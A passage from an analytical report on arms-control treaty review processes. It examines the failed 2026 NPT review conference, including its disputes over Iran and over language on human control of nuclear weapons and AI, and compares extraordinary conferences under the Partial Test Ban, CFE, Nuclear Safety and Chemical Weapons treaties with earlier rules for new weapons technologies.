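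No revision settled the dispute over Iran. The United States and Israel had bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025 and gone to war with Iran again in February 2026. The zero draft cited Iran's failure to meet its obligations to international inspectors and noted concern about attacks on its facilities. Iran objected to the first passage and the United States to the second. In his first revision, Viet dropped the passage on the attacks and softened the one on Iran's obligations, but Iran still refused to accept a reference to concerns about its nuclear programme. The last two versions included the words "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", and the final one put the whole paragraph in square brackets, which usually mark text that is not agreed. The US delegation insisted on keeping the reference, and Iran would not accept it.

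Viet then had to decide whether to propose the text formally. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, explains that formally proposing a text is one of a president's strongest powers, because it forces any objector to block consensus publicly. Depending on the wording, the objector would have been either Iran or the United States. Viet withheld the text and told reporters that nobody had blocked consensus because there had been none. He said he wanted to stay neutral. Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, reports that China had suggested withholding the text.

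The decision spared both governments a formal objection, but they still blamed each other. The American representative told the closing meeting that Iran had held the other parties hostage, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The decision also left unclear whether Iran was the only obstacle. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) argues that the disputes over North Korea or Zaporizhzhia might have blocked the document anyway. Elbahtimy noted that many of the treaty's usual supporters were by then indifferent to the text because Viet had removed so much to keep it viable.

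The parties had never before failed three times in a row. The conference opened ten months after the first strikes on Iran and two months after the second war began, a short lag for a five-year cycle. The short lag did not help the parties agree, and it may have made agreement harder because the fighting was so recent.

### What the drafts said about AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, three months after the tenth conference closed. The 2026 conference, 41 months later, was the first NPT review since chatbots came into wide use. The parties discussed AI almost entirely as a risk to nuclear command and control, the systems leaders would use to order a nuclear strike.

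The zero draft called for human control over nuclear weapons at all times. Many states supported this, and several wanted it to cover decisions on nuclear use explicitly. Viet's first revision added a reference to the risks from emerging technologies, "in particular artificial intelligence" (Arms Control Association, *Into the Final Week*, 2026). The second revision kept the call for human control. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026) compared the second and third revisions and found that the third had neither the call nor the reference to AI risks, only a mention of discussions on the "risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" in a list of voluntary measures.

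In *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, Sethi and Samudra (2026) list Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland, South Korea and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, among the supporters of language on human control. Russia called it unnecessary. Sethi and Samudra infer that the nuclear-armed states want to keep the question as a bargaining chip. That may be true of Russia, but the evidence about the others is weak, since Rauf reports that only Russia opposed the language on AI in earlier drafts.

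The parties had the passage for two weeks, and under the consensus rule one determined objector was enough to remove it. An event-triggered review would not have prevented that. The schedule matters more now, because the next review conference is not until 2031. A preparatory session in 2028 could take up the matter, although such sessions seldom decide anything of substance.

### What the cycle has achieved

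The 1995 conference is the best evidence in the cycle's favour, because the promise of future reviews helped make a permanent treaty acceptable. Non-nuclear states gave up the treaty's expiry date, their main source of leverage, in return for regular reviews, a set of disarmament principles and the resolution on the Middle East. Canada described the idea as "permanence with accountability". The parties adopted indefinite extension without a vote because a majority for it clearly existed. However, the pressure to agree came from the treaty's 25-year term, so 1995 is weaker evidence for an ordinary review conference, which can fail without putting the treaty's existence at risk.

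The 2000 conference had no such deadline and still produced the 13 steps, which included an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their arsenals. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *The NPT over time* gives most of the credit to the New Agenda Coalition, a group of middle powers that negotiated the commitments. In 2010 the parties reaffirmed the steps within a 64-point plan that also covered non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Diplomats still cite both documents, and in 2026 the large majority of states welcomed wording in the zero draft that reaffirmed both.

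States have a poor record of carrying out what review conferences agree. The 2010 plan endorsed a 2012 conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, but the conference never took place as planned. The treaty banning all nuclear tests has still not entered into force. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

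Because of the cycle, governments are also expected to report on what they have done, though the quality of the reports varies. The European Leadership Network's *An overview of State Parties' proposals submitted to the Working Group* (2023) lists irregular and uneven reporting on disarmament among the problems that parties wanted to fix, along with wide differences in what the nuclear-weapon states disclose. Under the third revision of 2026, each of the five nuclear-weapon states would have had a session on its report at every review conference, with UN officials collecting questions in advance. Viet's final draft limited these sessions to the next cycle, made them private and dropped the requirement for interactive discussion.

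Weaker states also get a hearing every five years without having to ask for one. Even a country with no allies on an issue can raise it, and the nuclear-weapon states have to listen and usually reply. This had some effect in 2026, when the United States tried to remove support for the test-ban treaty from the draft and most of the other parties kept it in. A request trigger would help such states less, because they would first have to persuade many other governments to call a meeting.

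### Is a missing final document a fair measure of failure?

Governments and journalists usually judge a review conference by whether it adopts a final document. Jayantha Dhanapala, who presided over the 1995 conference, wrote for Pugwash (2010), an organisation of scientists concerned with disarmament, that analysts briefly debate whether each conference succeeded and then forget it until the next one. The treaty's obligations don't depend on the document, as Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out after the 2026 conference closed. Chatham House adds that far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than analysts in the 1960s feared, and this remained true through conferences that ended without a document.

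Adopting a document can also be worse than adopting none. In 2010 the parties expressed concern about the humanitarian consequences of "any use" of nuclear weapons. The final draft of 2026 referred only to "nuclear war". Sethi and Samudra point out that this could imply that a more limited use is acceptable. If the parties had adopted this draft, the nuclear-weapon states could have cited it as the most recent agreed wording.

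Elbahtimy rejects the argument that the document does not matter. He argues that a treaty draws its strength from the political authority its parties give it, and that the treaty is losing that authority as its parties repeatedly fail to agree on what it is for. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, regards the failure as a missed chance to reaffirm commitments at a dangerous time. Neither shows that any government has changed its nuclear policy because a conference failed, and such an effect would be hard to separate from the effects of the wars and arms build-ups that caused the failure.

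The missing document is therefore weak evidence about the health of the treaty and better evidence about the conference. A review conference is meant to reach a shared judgement, and the parties have not done so since 2000. They could settle for less. Proposals in 2023 included adopting separate decisions on individual topics and publishing a chair's summary that distinguishes what the parties agree on from what they don't. On the last day in 2026, the United States asked the parties to adopt the section on the review process by itself. Japan supported the idea, Russia rejected it, and China called it a selective approach to a package. Chatham House lists Iran as a third opponent. A state that gives way on one topic to gain on another has little reason to accept separate decisions on each.

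### North Korea's withdrawal in 2003

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 10 January 2003, about 28 months before the next review conference was due in May 2005. Even with the full three months' notice, the withdrawal would take effect two years before the conference opened. North Korea claimed it needed to give only one more day's notice, because it had given notice in 1993 and suspended it just before the three months ran out.

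The parties held a preparatory session in 2003, but it opened on 28 April, 18 days after the three-month notice period for North Korea's withdrawal would have ended. The chair avoided ruling on whether North Korea was still a party by keeping the country's nameplate in his own custody. The 2005 review conference ended without an agreed outcome. According to the Arms Control Association, other parties still do not accept the withdrawal as legally valid.

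An earlier meeting might not have changed North Korea's decision. The UN Security Council could meet at any time but took no action that spring, and the main negotiations moved to talks among six governments in August. Still, an extraordinary conference would have let the other parties agree, within the notice period, on whether the withdrawal was valid and what consequences it should have. A clause like the CFE Treaty's, which makes a withdrawal notice an event trigger, would have required them to hold one.

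### Canada's proposals and the state of reform

Canada campaigned for a decade, starting in 2004, to close this gap. *Overcoming the NPT's "institutional deficit"*, a history of the effort, lists its three priorities as annual meetings of the parties, a standing body of past, present and future chairs, and a way to convene extraordinary meetings.

The fullest version is the 2010 working paper, which Canada submitted with 16 other states, including Australia, Germany, Japan, Mexico and Nigeria. It would have replaced the usual three preparatory sessions with three annual conferences of five working days, each able to make substantive decisions, and one preparatory session of seven days. If the review conference were also cut from four weeks to three, the cycle would need 37 days of meetings instead of 50. The sponsors estimated the saving at about $3.5 million out of $8.7 million, far more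 than the $175,000 a year they wanted for a full-time treaty officer.

The paper also provided for an extraordinary meeting in "a situation that threatens the integrity or viability of the Treaty". Any one of the three depositaries could call it if the next scheduled meeting was more than three months away, and the depositaries would have to call one if a majority of the parties asked. Together with the annual conferences, this would have made a hybrid clause, which the sponsors said needed no amendment to the treaty. It would have narrowly covered North Korea's withdrawal, which was announced three and a half months before the 2003 preparatory session.

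The request route would have been hard to use, since it would take 96 of today's 191 parties. The quicker route depended on one of the depositary governments (Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States). Depositaries normally do clerical work, but this route would have had one make a political decision about what threatens the treaty.

The history of the campaign attributes the opposition to "quarters less interested in having more effective tools of accountability". This is the supporters' view of their opponents, but it fits the five nuclear-weapon states, which have the most to account for at a disarmament review. According to Elbahtimy, they were still reluctant in 2026 to accept sessions on their national reports. The working paper's sponsors seem to have expected other objections too, since they stressed that the changes would not distract from disarmament, add to the UN's overall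 budget for the treaty, or affect the roles of the Security Council and the IAEA.

The parties did not adopt the annual conferences or the extraordinary meetings in 2010, and the next cycle kept its three preparatory sessions. When a working group on the review process met in 2023, a support unit still had wide backing, and several governments wanted a bureau of chairs. The European Leadership Network's list of proposals does not include extraordinary meetings.

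Reform of the review process has since gone backwards, if anything. The 2025 preparatory session and the 2026 conference both failed to adopt a decision on it. On 21 May 2026 the Netherlands and several other states proposed holding only two preparatory sessions and bringing the next conference forward to 2030. Rauf, who helped to draft the 1995 and 2000 reforms, objected that this would leave less time to hold the nuclear-weapon states to account. The proposal failed, and the parties instead scheduled preparatory sessions for 2028, 2029 and 2030 and a conference for 2031. This leaves them without any formal NPT meeting for almost two years after the 2026 conference.

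### The nuclear ban treaty's first review

Six months later, the parties to the nuclear ban treaty held their first review conference, also in New York, from 30 November to 4 December 2026. The treaty had 75 parties and 26 further signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reported that the parties adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus. The declaration rejects nuclear deterrence as a fallacy, according to the Jiji Press report *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026).

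Membership probably explains most of the difference. Every party to the ban treaty had already renounced nuclear weapons and the threat to use them when it joined, so a declaration against deterrence required no new commitment. Canada, Iran, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the countries at the centre of the NPT's last three failures, have not joined the ban treaty, and neither has Israel.

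Divided parties can still reach agreement. The NPT's parties disagreed about disarmament in 2000 and 2010 too, but adopted substantial texts both times. In 1985, with nuclear arsenals close to their Cold War peak, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to get a final declaration adopted. Whether the major powers want a result in a given year seems to matter as much as the range of views among the parties.

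The parties at the ban treaty's conference did not settle everything either, despite their shared views. They agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it.

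## What happened when states called a conference outside the schedule?

The NPT has no clause for calling an extraordinary conference, but several other treaties do, and their parties have used them. Four cases between 1991 and 2018 show how such clauses work. They concern nuclear testing, conventional forces in Europe, nuclear safety and chemical weapons.

### The Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1991

In the 1980s, talks on banning underground nuclear tests had stalled. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of national legislators, saw that parties to the Partial Test Ban Treaty could force a conference without the nuclear powers' agreement. If one third of the parties asked, the three depositaries would have to hold a conference on an amendment extending the ban to underground tests.

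Indonesia, Mexico, Peru, Sri Lanka, Venezuela and Yugoslavia submitted the amendment on 5 August 1988, the treaty's 25th anniversary. In *Partial Test Ban Treaty Amendment Conference Is ... On!*, Faille (1989) reports that Tanzania and Papua New Guinea took the requests for a conference past one third of the treaty's parties in March 1989, when about 40 countries had asked. Faille, who worked for the parliamentarians' network, describes very personal lobbying. Togo, for example, joined after a nun in New York wrote to its president.

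With no deadline to meet, the depositaries were slow. A minister's answer in Hansard (1989), the record of the British Parliament, shows that on 2 November 1989 they announced a conference for January 1991. By then, at least seven months had passed since requests had come from more than one third of the parties. The parties held an organisational meeting in New York from 29 May to 8 June 1990, according to the United Nations' *Record of decisions* (1990). The conference opened on 7 January 1991, about 22 months after the requests passed that threshold and 29 months after the proposal.

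Each depositary can veto amendments. Under the text in the Centre for International Law's *1963 Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* (1963), an amendment that enters into force binds every party, even those that voted against it. Without the veto, a majority consisting mostly of states without nuclear weapons could have outlawed American and British tests.

The United Kingdom and the United States made clear they would block any ban on underground testing. The amendment's supporters settled for a decision that let the conference's president, Ali Alatas of Indonesia, hold consultations and perhaps reconvene the conference later. It passed by 74 votes to two, with 19 abstentions, mainly from NATO members. *Unfinished Business*, UNIDIR's history of the test-ban negotiations, explains that the veto did not apply because the decision was procedural. Britain later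 defended its vote against the decision by saying that the best place to discuss testing was the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva (Hansard, 1991). That forum works by consensus, so Britain had a veto there too.

The Conference on Disarmament agreed on a mandate to negotiate a complete test ban on 10 August 1993, and the talks began the following January. UNIDIR gives the amendment conference some of the credit, because Alatas and his allies could use the possibility of reconvening it to apply pressure. However, its account of the intervening years points mainly to other causes. President Mitterrand suspended French tests in April 1992, soon after the Greens won almost 15% of the vote in regional elections. In the United States, senators attached a nine-month moratorium to a spending bill that also contained money for states President Bush wanted to win. President Clinton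 extended the moratorium in July 1993, which gave the Geneva talks their final impetus.

None of these decisions depended on the conference. It gave diplomats some useful research on how to verify a ban. Mexico's Miguel Marín Bosch, one of its leading figures, became the non-aligned states' choice to chair the Geneva negotiations, though Britain resisted his appointment for a week, partly because of his role in 1991. The conference probably made the later talks a little easier, but they would very likely have happened without it.

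### The CFE Treaty, 2007

Russia's request in 2007 came from an eight-year-old dispute. In 1999, the parties had signed an adapted version of the CFE Treaty to suit a Europe without the Warsaw Pact. NATO's members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised at a summit in Istanbul that year. By 2007, only Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine had approved the adapted treaty.

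On 26 April, President Putin threatened to freeze Russia's obligations unless NATO's members moved faster. Russia requested the conference on 28 May, and it opened in Vienna 15 days later. According to the OSCE, Russia cited the effects of NATO enlargement and the "foot-dragging" over ratification. The next regular review was not due until 2011.

The Russian delegation circulated six proposals, which Peuch (2007) describes in *Russia*. They included bringing the adapted treaty into force by July 2008, lowering the limits on NATO's forces, and bringing Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania into the treaty. Russia also wanted to abolish the flank limits, which restricted where it could station heavy weapons on its own territory, but NATO's members had said they would keep them.

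The 22 NATO members in the treaty offered a draft final document of their own on 13 June. The text, attached to NATO's *Statement by Italian Delegation at CFE Extraordinary Conference* (2007), proposed talks on several of Russia's concerns and another extraordinary conference in the autumn. It would also have committed the parties to do nothing that harmed the adapted treaty's prospects until that treaty took effect. That commitment would have made it harder for Russia to carry out Putin's threat.

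The conference could have lasted three weeks, but it closed on 15 June without a joint statement. Russia announced its suspension 29 days later, and the suspension took effect that December. The American envoy, Daniel Fried, had pointed out during the conference that the treaty has no provision for suspension. The Russian newspaper *Kommersant* had predicted on 14 June that Moscow would first stop implementing the treaty and then withdraw. Russia withdrew in 2023.

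Russia may have seen the conference as a last attempt at a settlement, or as a necessary step before a suspension it had already decided on. The evidence fits both. Consultations between Russia and NATO had failed earlier in the year, and neither side brought a position the other was likely to accept. Because the clause lets a single party call a conference, Russia did not have to find out beforehand whether any other government would support its proposals.

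### The Convention on Nuclear Safety, 2012 and 2015

The nuclear safety case began on 11 March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The convention's parties were already due to hold their fifth review meeting from 4 to 14 April. The national reports for that meeting predated the accident, so the parties could not review it properly. They agreed instead to hold an extraordinary meeting the following year.

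The scheduled meeting made the extraordinary one easier to call. Because the states were already meeting, a majority vote was enough. If the tsunami had come two months later, a government would have had to collect written support from other governments around the world.

The extraordinary meeting ran from 27 to 31 August 2012, according to the IAEA's *Final Summary Report* (2012). It opened 535 days after the accident and about 500 days after the parties had agreed to hold it. The delay gave the parties time to prepare. The Council of the European Union's *Report prepared for the Second Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS) Extraordinary Meeting* (2012) shows that each party was to write a short report organised by topic, whereas regular reports go through the convention article by article. Investigators also needed time to establish what had gone wrong, and governments needed time to test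 their own reactors against similar disasters, so an earlier conference would have had less to discuss. Even so, the extraordinary meeting took place 19 months before the next regular one. According to World Nuclear News' *Fukushima lessons discussed* (2012), 64 of the 75 parties attended.

The parties observed in 2012 that the displacement of people and the contamination of land after an accident required action by every national regulator, but they did not change the convention. In December 2013, Switzerland proposed an amendment requiring designers and builders of nuclear plants to aim to prevent releases that cause long-term contamination off the site. The same aim would apply to existing plants, which made the proposal expensive for countries with many old reactors.

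At their next scheduled meeting, in spring 2014, the parties voted by a two-thirds majority to hold a diplomatic conference on the amendment within a year. A working group under Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador, met eight times to prepare. Its participants wanted the conference to proceed by consensus, and the parties confirmed this when it opened in Vienna on 9 February 2015. If consensus had failed, the convention would have let them adopt the amendment by a vote of two-thirds of all the parties, or 52 of the 77.

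Diplomats said the United States and Russia opposed the amendment (Nasralla, 2015, *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*). Opponents argued that ratification by national parliaments would take years and delay safety improvements. Some diplomats also thought tougher obligations might discourage countries that were already reluctant to submit to peer review. Hans Wanner, head of the Swiss nuclear regulator, replied that the opposition was mainly political and that many countries feared the cost of refitting old plants.

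The parties adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety by consensus instead of the amendment, and the conference closed the same day. The declaration, whose text is in the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), keeps most of the Swiss aim for new plants. For existing plants, it calls for regular safety assessments and improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable". It isn't legally binding, but the parties agreed to report on it at their next regular review meeting and to examine one another's progress there.

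Wanner assessed the result differently in different outlets. He said in Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* that the goal of improving nuclear safety worldwide had not been achieved, but in *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, from ENSI, the regulator he led, he called the result a success for Switzerland and for nuclear safety worldwide.

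A vote might not have achieved much more. An amendment binds only the states that ratify it, and neither the United States nor Russia was likely to ratify. Grossi warned the conference that a split would create a "two tiered" system. The declaration covered all 77 parties from the first day, although it was less demanding. The Swiss proposal probably helped to get the declaration adopted, because opponents of the proposal who wanted to avoid a public split had to offer an alternative.

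### The Chemical Weapons Convention, June 2018

Before 2018, OPCW inspectors could establish that someone had used chemical weapons in Syria but had no mandate to say who. A joint UN-OPCW body had identified those responsible until its mandate ended in 2017. On 4 March 2018, attackers used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. On 29 May, the United Kingdom and ten other states, including France, Germany, Japan and the United States, asked for a special session of the OPCW's members.

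The eleven secured the 64 supporters they needed, and the session opened on 26 June, 28 days after the request and 114 days after the Salisbury attack. China, Iran, Russia, Syria and Venezuela objected in a joint statement. McLeish reports in *Chemical weapons* that they doubted the requesting states were really concerned about their commitments under the convention.

The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session of the Conference* (2018) shows that opponents contested every stage. Members first had to vote on the single-item agenda, which they adopted by 98 votes to nine. They then rejected five amendments that Belarus, Burundi, Iran, Kazakhstan and Venezuela had proposed to a British draft decision. None won more than 23 votes, and each had at least 76 against it. Russia and China withdrew a rival draft in favour of one from Burundi, which Burundi withdrew after the main vote.

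The members adopted the British draft on 27 June by 82 votes to 24. McLeish reports 26 abstentions. Abstentions don't count towards the two-thirds majority, so the draft needed 71 of the 106 votes cast, 11 fewer than it received. If abstentions had counted, the draft would have failed with 62% of 132 votes. The 82 supporters were fewer than half of the convention's 193 members.

The OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) gave the organisation two new powers. Its staff must identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria that its fact-finding mission has confirmed or judged likely, unless the earlier joint body has already reported on them. The director-general may also help any other member identify the attackers if that member asks for help while investigating a suspected attack on its own territory. The decision listed four attacks in Syria whose perpetrators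 were still unknown. In April 2020, the new investigators attributed three of them, at Ltamenah in March 2017, to the Syrian air force.

Russia objected mainly on legal grounds, arguing that attributing an attack is part of coercive action against a state, which only the UN Security Council can take. Iran said the convention gave the OPCW's staff no right to assign responsibility. Syria listed eight reasons for voting against, including a claim that the sponsors had used threats and intimidation. India, the Philippines and South Africa also voted against, and Malaysia later called the decision a "rushed job".

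Several opponents argued that the OPCW could acquire this power only through an amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Requiring one would have changed the result by giving Russia a veto, because a single negative vote defeats an amendment. Supporters relied on a provision that lets the members make decisions on any matter within the convention's scope.

The opponents then tried to block funding for the new work. In October, the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council voted on a budget that included it. The budget needed 28 votes but received 27, with five against and eight abstentions. The full membership passed the budget at its regular annual session in November by 99 votes to 27.

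### The scheduled chemical weapons review that November

The convention's fourth review conference opened on 21 November 2018, the day after that annual session was due to end, with 150 members taking part. It could discuss the whole convention, from the destruction of stockpiles to industrial inspections and economic development. Delegates worked on the principle that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed, according to the OPCW's *Chairperson's Report of the Proceedings of the Fourth Special Session* (2018). After six committee meetings, they had provisionally agreed on many paragraphs but not on the passages about attribution and the use of chemical weapons.

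The chair, Agustín Vásquez Gómez of El Salvador, wrote a compromise text the day before the conference was due to close. It did not win consensus either, and he published it as his own report. France then read out a declaration on behalf of 57 states, calling the renewed use of chemical weapons the most alarming development of the day. Russia issued another on behalf of 26 states, blaming the disunity on the politicisation of the issue.

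In the same year, the same members adopted a major decision at an extraordinary session and failed to adopt a report at a scheduled conference. The decision rule explains more of this difference than how the meetings were called. Twenty-four states opposed the June decision, and any of them could have blocked it under consensus. The November conference did not vote on its report, although the convention's voting rules would have allowed it to.

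The eleven states would probably also have won if they had waited and brought their draft to the annual session, which opened on 19 November. At that scheduled meeting, the same members passed the disputed budget by a vote and rejected, by 82 votes to 30, a proposal from China and Russia to send the June decision's follow-up to a working group. Voting made the June decision possible, and the request brought it forward by almost five months. The single-item agenda may also have helped, because opponents could not trade their consent for concessions on other topics.

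The June decision may have contributed to the failure in November. McLeish describes three groups at the review conference: supporters of the decision, opponents of it, and a quiet group that saw no way to bridge the gap. Without the special session, the members would still have disagreed about Syria, but they would not have had to agree on how to describe a decision that 24 of them had voted against. States that win a contested vote at an extraordinary conference may find it harder to reach consensus at the next scheduled one.

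### Comparing the four cases

| | Partial Test Ban Treaty | CFE Treaty | Convention on Nuclear Safety | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | About 40 states, for an amendment that six had proposed | Russia | The parties at their 2011 review meeting | Eleven states, with the support of at least 64 |
| Threshold | One third of the parties | One party | A majority at the meeting | One third of the members |
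| Occasion | Stalled talks on a test ban | NATO members' refusal to ratify the adapted treaty | The Fukushima accident | Chemical attacks in Syria and Salisbury |
| Time from request or agreement to opening | About 660 days after requests passed one third | 15 days | About 500 days | 28 days |
| Deadline in the rules | None | 15 days | None for a meeting called this way | 30 days |
| Next scheduled review | None | 2011, four years later | March 2014, 19 months later | November 2018, five months later |
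| Agenda | One amendment | Russia's stated concerns | Lessons of Fukushima, by topic | One item, on the use of chemical weapons |
| Decision rule | Majority of all the parties including the three depositaries for an amendment; no veto on procedure | Consensus in practice | Consensus | Two-thirds of votes cast |
| Outcome | Mandate for further consultations | No joint statement | Conclusions on safety, with no change to the convention | Power to attribute attacks |
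| Aftermath | Separate test-ban talks from 1994 | Russian suspension in December 2007 | Failed amendment and the Vienna Declaration in 2015 | Budget dispute, and no agreed report at the November review |

Convening times varied widely and closely followed the treaties' clauses. Conferences opened on the last permitted day or two days before it when the rules set a deadline, but took 16 months or more to convene when there was none. A deadline evidently works even in a treaty with almost 200 members. For nuclear safety, though, the parties had a good reason to wait.

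Only the conferences on Fukushima and the chemical attacks followed sudden events. The other two were about disputes that had lasted for years, and the governments that called them chose the timing. A government can therefore use a request trigger to respond to slow change, but it will do so when the moment suits its own politics, which may be long after the change began.

The outcomes are harder to interpret. Three of the four conferences produced something, but this record can't be fairly compared with the NPT's five agreed outcomes in eleven scheduled conferences. The numbers are small, and states usually call an extraordinary conference when something has already gone wrong, while scheduled conferences take place in good years and bad ones. The two groups would therefore have different results even if the way of convening them made no difference.

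A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose one year in four is tense, and parties reach agreement at 70% of conferences in calm years and 20% in tense ones, whether or not the conference was scheduled. Scheduled conferences would then succeed 57.5% of the time. If states called extraordinary conferences only in tense years, those would succeed 20% of the time. An observer who compared the two figures would conclude that triggers make agreement much less likely, even though they have no effect in this example.

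The bias can also run in the other direction, because governments can wait until they expect to win. In 2018, the eleven states needed 64 supporters to hold the session, and 71 votes were enough to pass their draft. Gathering supporters gave them a rough count of the likely votes, and they could have quietly dropped the idea if they had found too few. Russia didn't have to gather supporters in 2007, and it may not have needed an agreement to get what it wanted. A request threshold therefore affects which conferences take place as well as how soon they open, and a high threshold will tend to make triggered review look more successful than it is.

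The record doesn't include conferences that never happened. A government may win a concession by threatening to call one, or may give up when it cannot find enough support. The most informative comparison would be between requests that narrowly reached the threshold and those that narrowly missed it, since the disputes behind them should be similar. There have been too few extraordinary conferences to make that comparison.

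The 2018 chemical weapons meetings come closest to a fair comparison of unscheduled and scheduled conferences, because the members and the main dispute were the same in June and November. But the June vote changed the conditions for the November review. Such differences in circumstances affect convening times less than outcomes, because a deadline of 15 or 30 days applies regardless of how angry the parties are or what they hope to gain.

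## How have review clauses coped with new technology before?

The four extraordinary conferences between 1991 and 2018 dealt with weapons and reactors that had changed little since the treaties were written. Governments have also made rules for technologies that were changing quickly. The parties held scheduled meetings on warships, autonomous weapons and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A government had to request the conference on laser weapons, and the ban on bombing from the air expired two years before anyone met to renew it.

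### Bombs from balloons

At the First Hague Peace Conference in 1899, governments agreed that for five years they would not drop projectiles or explosives from balloons or by "other new methods of a similar nature" (*Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching*). Armies had used balloons only on a small scale by then, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*, but people speculated a great deal about what aircraft might do in a future war.

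The delegates first leaned towards a permanent ban on bombing from the air. William Crozier, an American army captain, persuaded them to make it temporary. He argued that bombs from an unsteerable balloon would hit soldiers and civilians alike, but that a steerable and accurate craft might strike at the decisive point and shorten a battle. He proposed a five-year ban because nobody knew which kind of craft would be developed. His reasoning matches the case for limited terms that Koremenos later set out.

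The Dutch treaty record, Overheid.nl's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*, dates the ban from 4 September 1900 to 4 September 1905. Nothing in the declaration obliged the parties to meet before it expired, and the Russo-Japanese War delayed the second peace conference until June 1907. Governments renewed the ban that October, more than two years after it had lapsed. Since the ban began, the Wright brothers had flown and the great powers had become more cautious about giving up air attack. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia stayed out of the new declaration, and Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify it.

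Unlike a failed review, a failed renewal ends the rule. As flight improved, governments that wanted a free hand only had to do nothing.

The declaration, reprinted in *Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives* (1915), renewed the ban until the close of the Third Peace Conference. Governments expected to hold that conference in about 1915, but the First World War broke out and they never did. The declaration is therefore still formally in force, but it has no practical effect. It restrained nobody in 1914 because it applied only in wars between its parties and ceased to apply once a country outside the declaration joined in.

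The 1907 conference also made a more durable change, adding the words "by whatever means" to an existing ban on bombarding undefended towns. This was a compromise with delegates who had wanted a permanent ban on air attack. It forbids much less than they wanted, but it covered aeroplanes without naming them and needed no renewal as aircraft improved.

### Battleships and the conference of 1930

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the United States. Its Article XXI is an early hybrid clause. Any of the five could require a conference if it judged that a change of circumstances had materially affected its security at sea. The United States also had to arrange a conference as soon as possible after the treaty had been in force for eight years, to consider what changes "technical and scientific developments" had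 made necessary. The treaty took effect when the powers deposited their ratifications on 17 August 1923, according to *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), so the conference fell due in August 1931.

The powers met for the scheduled review in London on 21 January 1930, 19 months early. Britain's invitation had proposed to deal with the questions in the second paragraph of Article XXI. They had a practical reason to hurry, since the treaty allowed Britain, Japan and the United States to start replacing old battleships in 1931 and all three preferred to save the money. They agreed to build no replacements until the end of 1936.

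The London conference also closed two gaps that navies had found in the 1922 treaty. That treaty counted a ship as an aircraft carrier only if it displaced more than 10,000 tons, and Japan had begun a smaller one to stay outside the limits. The new treaty counted carriers of any size. The old treaty had also capped the size of cruisers but not their number, which had led to a building race. Britain, Japan and the United States now accepted limits on their cruiser totals.

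No power appears to have used the request trigger, although a single government could invoke it, as under the CFE Treaty. When the cruiser race began to worry President Coolidge in 1927, he instead invited the other powers to a conference in Geneva. France and Italy declined, and the remaining three failed to agree. A formal request would have obliged all five to attend, but any amendment still needed their mutual agreement, so it might have achieved no more. Ending the treaty required two years' notice but no other government's consent. Japan, which resented its lower ratio of ships, gave that notice in December 1934.

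### Blinding lasers, 1995

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980 restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Each kind of weapon has its own protocol, which binds only the states that join it, so the parties can add rules on a new weapon without reopening the existing protocols. The convention set no date for a review, but Article 8 let any single party request a conference if none had been held within ten years of the convention's entry into force in December 1983. France requested one in 1993, chiefly because of the harm landmines were doing to civilians.

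Lasers were a side issue at the review conference, but others had already done the preparatory work. Sweden and Switzerland had raised the danger at a Red Cross conference in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) then held four specialist meetings between 1989 and 1991 and published their findings in 1993. Sweden pressed for a protocol during the expert sessions before the review conference, so delegates arrived with a draft and an agreed body of medical evidence.

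The conference opened in Vienna on 25 September 1995 and adopted the protocol on 13 October. It bans the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. The ban was timely, since a Chinese company was already offering such a weapon at arms fairs and the US Army was developing one, which the Pentagon cancelled that October. The protocol took effect in July 1998, 33 months after adoption, once 20 states had accepted it. The Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says the protocol had 111 parties by May 2026 and describes it as a case of banning a weapon before its use.

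France's request led to the conference, but about two years passed before it opened. Holding a conference also did not guarantee agreement. Delegates in Vienna could not agree on landmines, the subject they had come to discuss, and had to resume talks twice in 1996. The result disappointed many governments, which negotiated a separate ban the following year.

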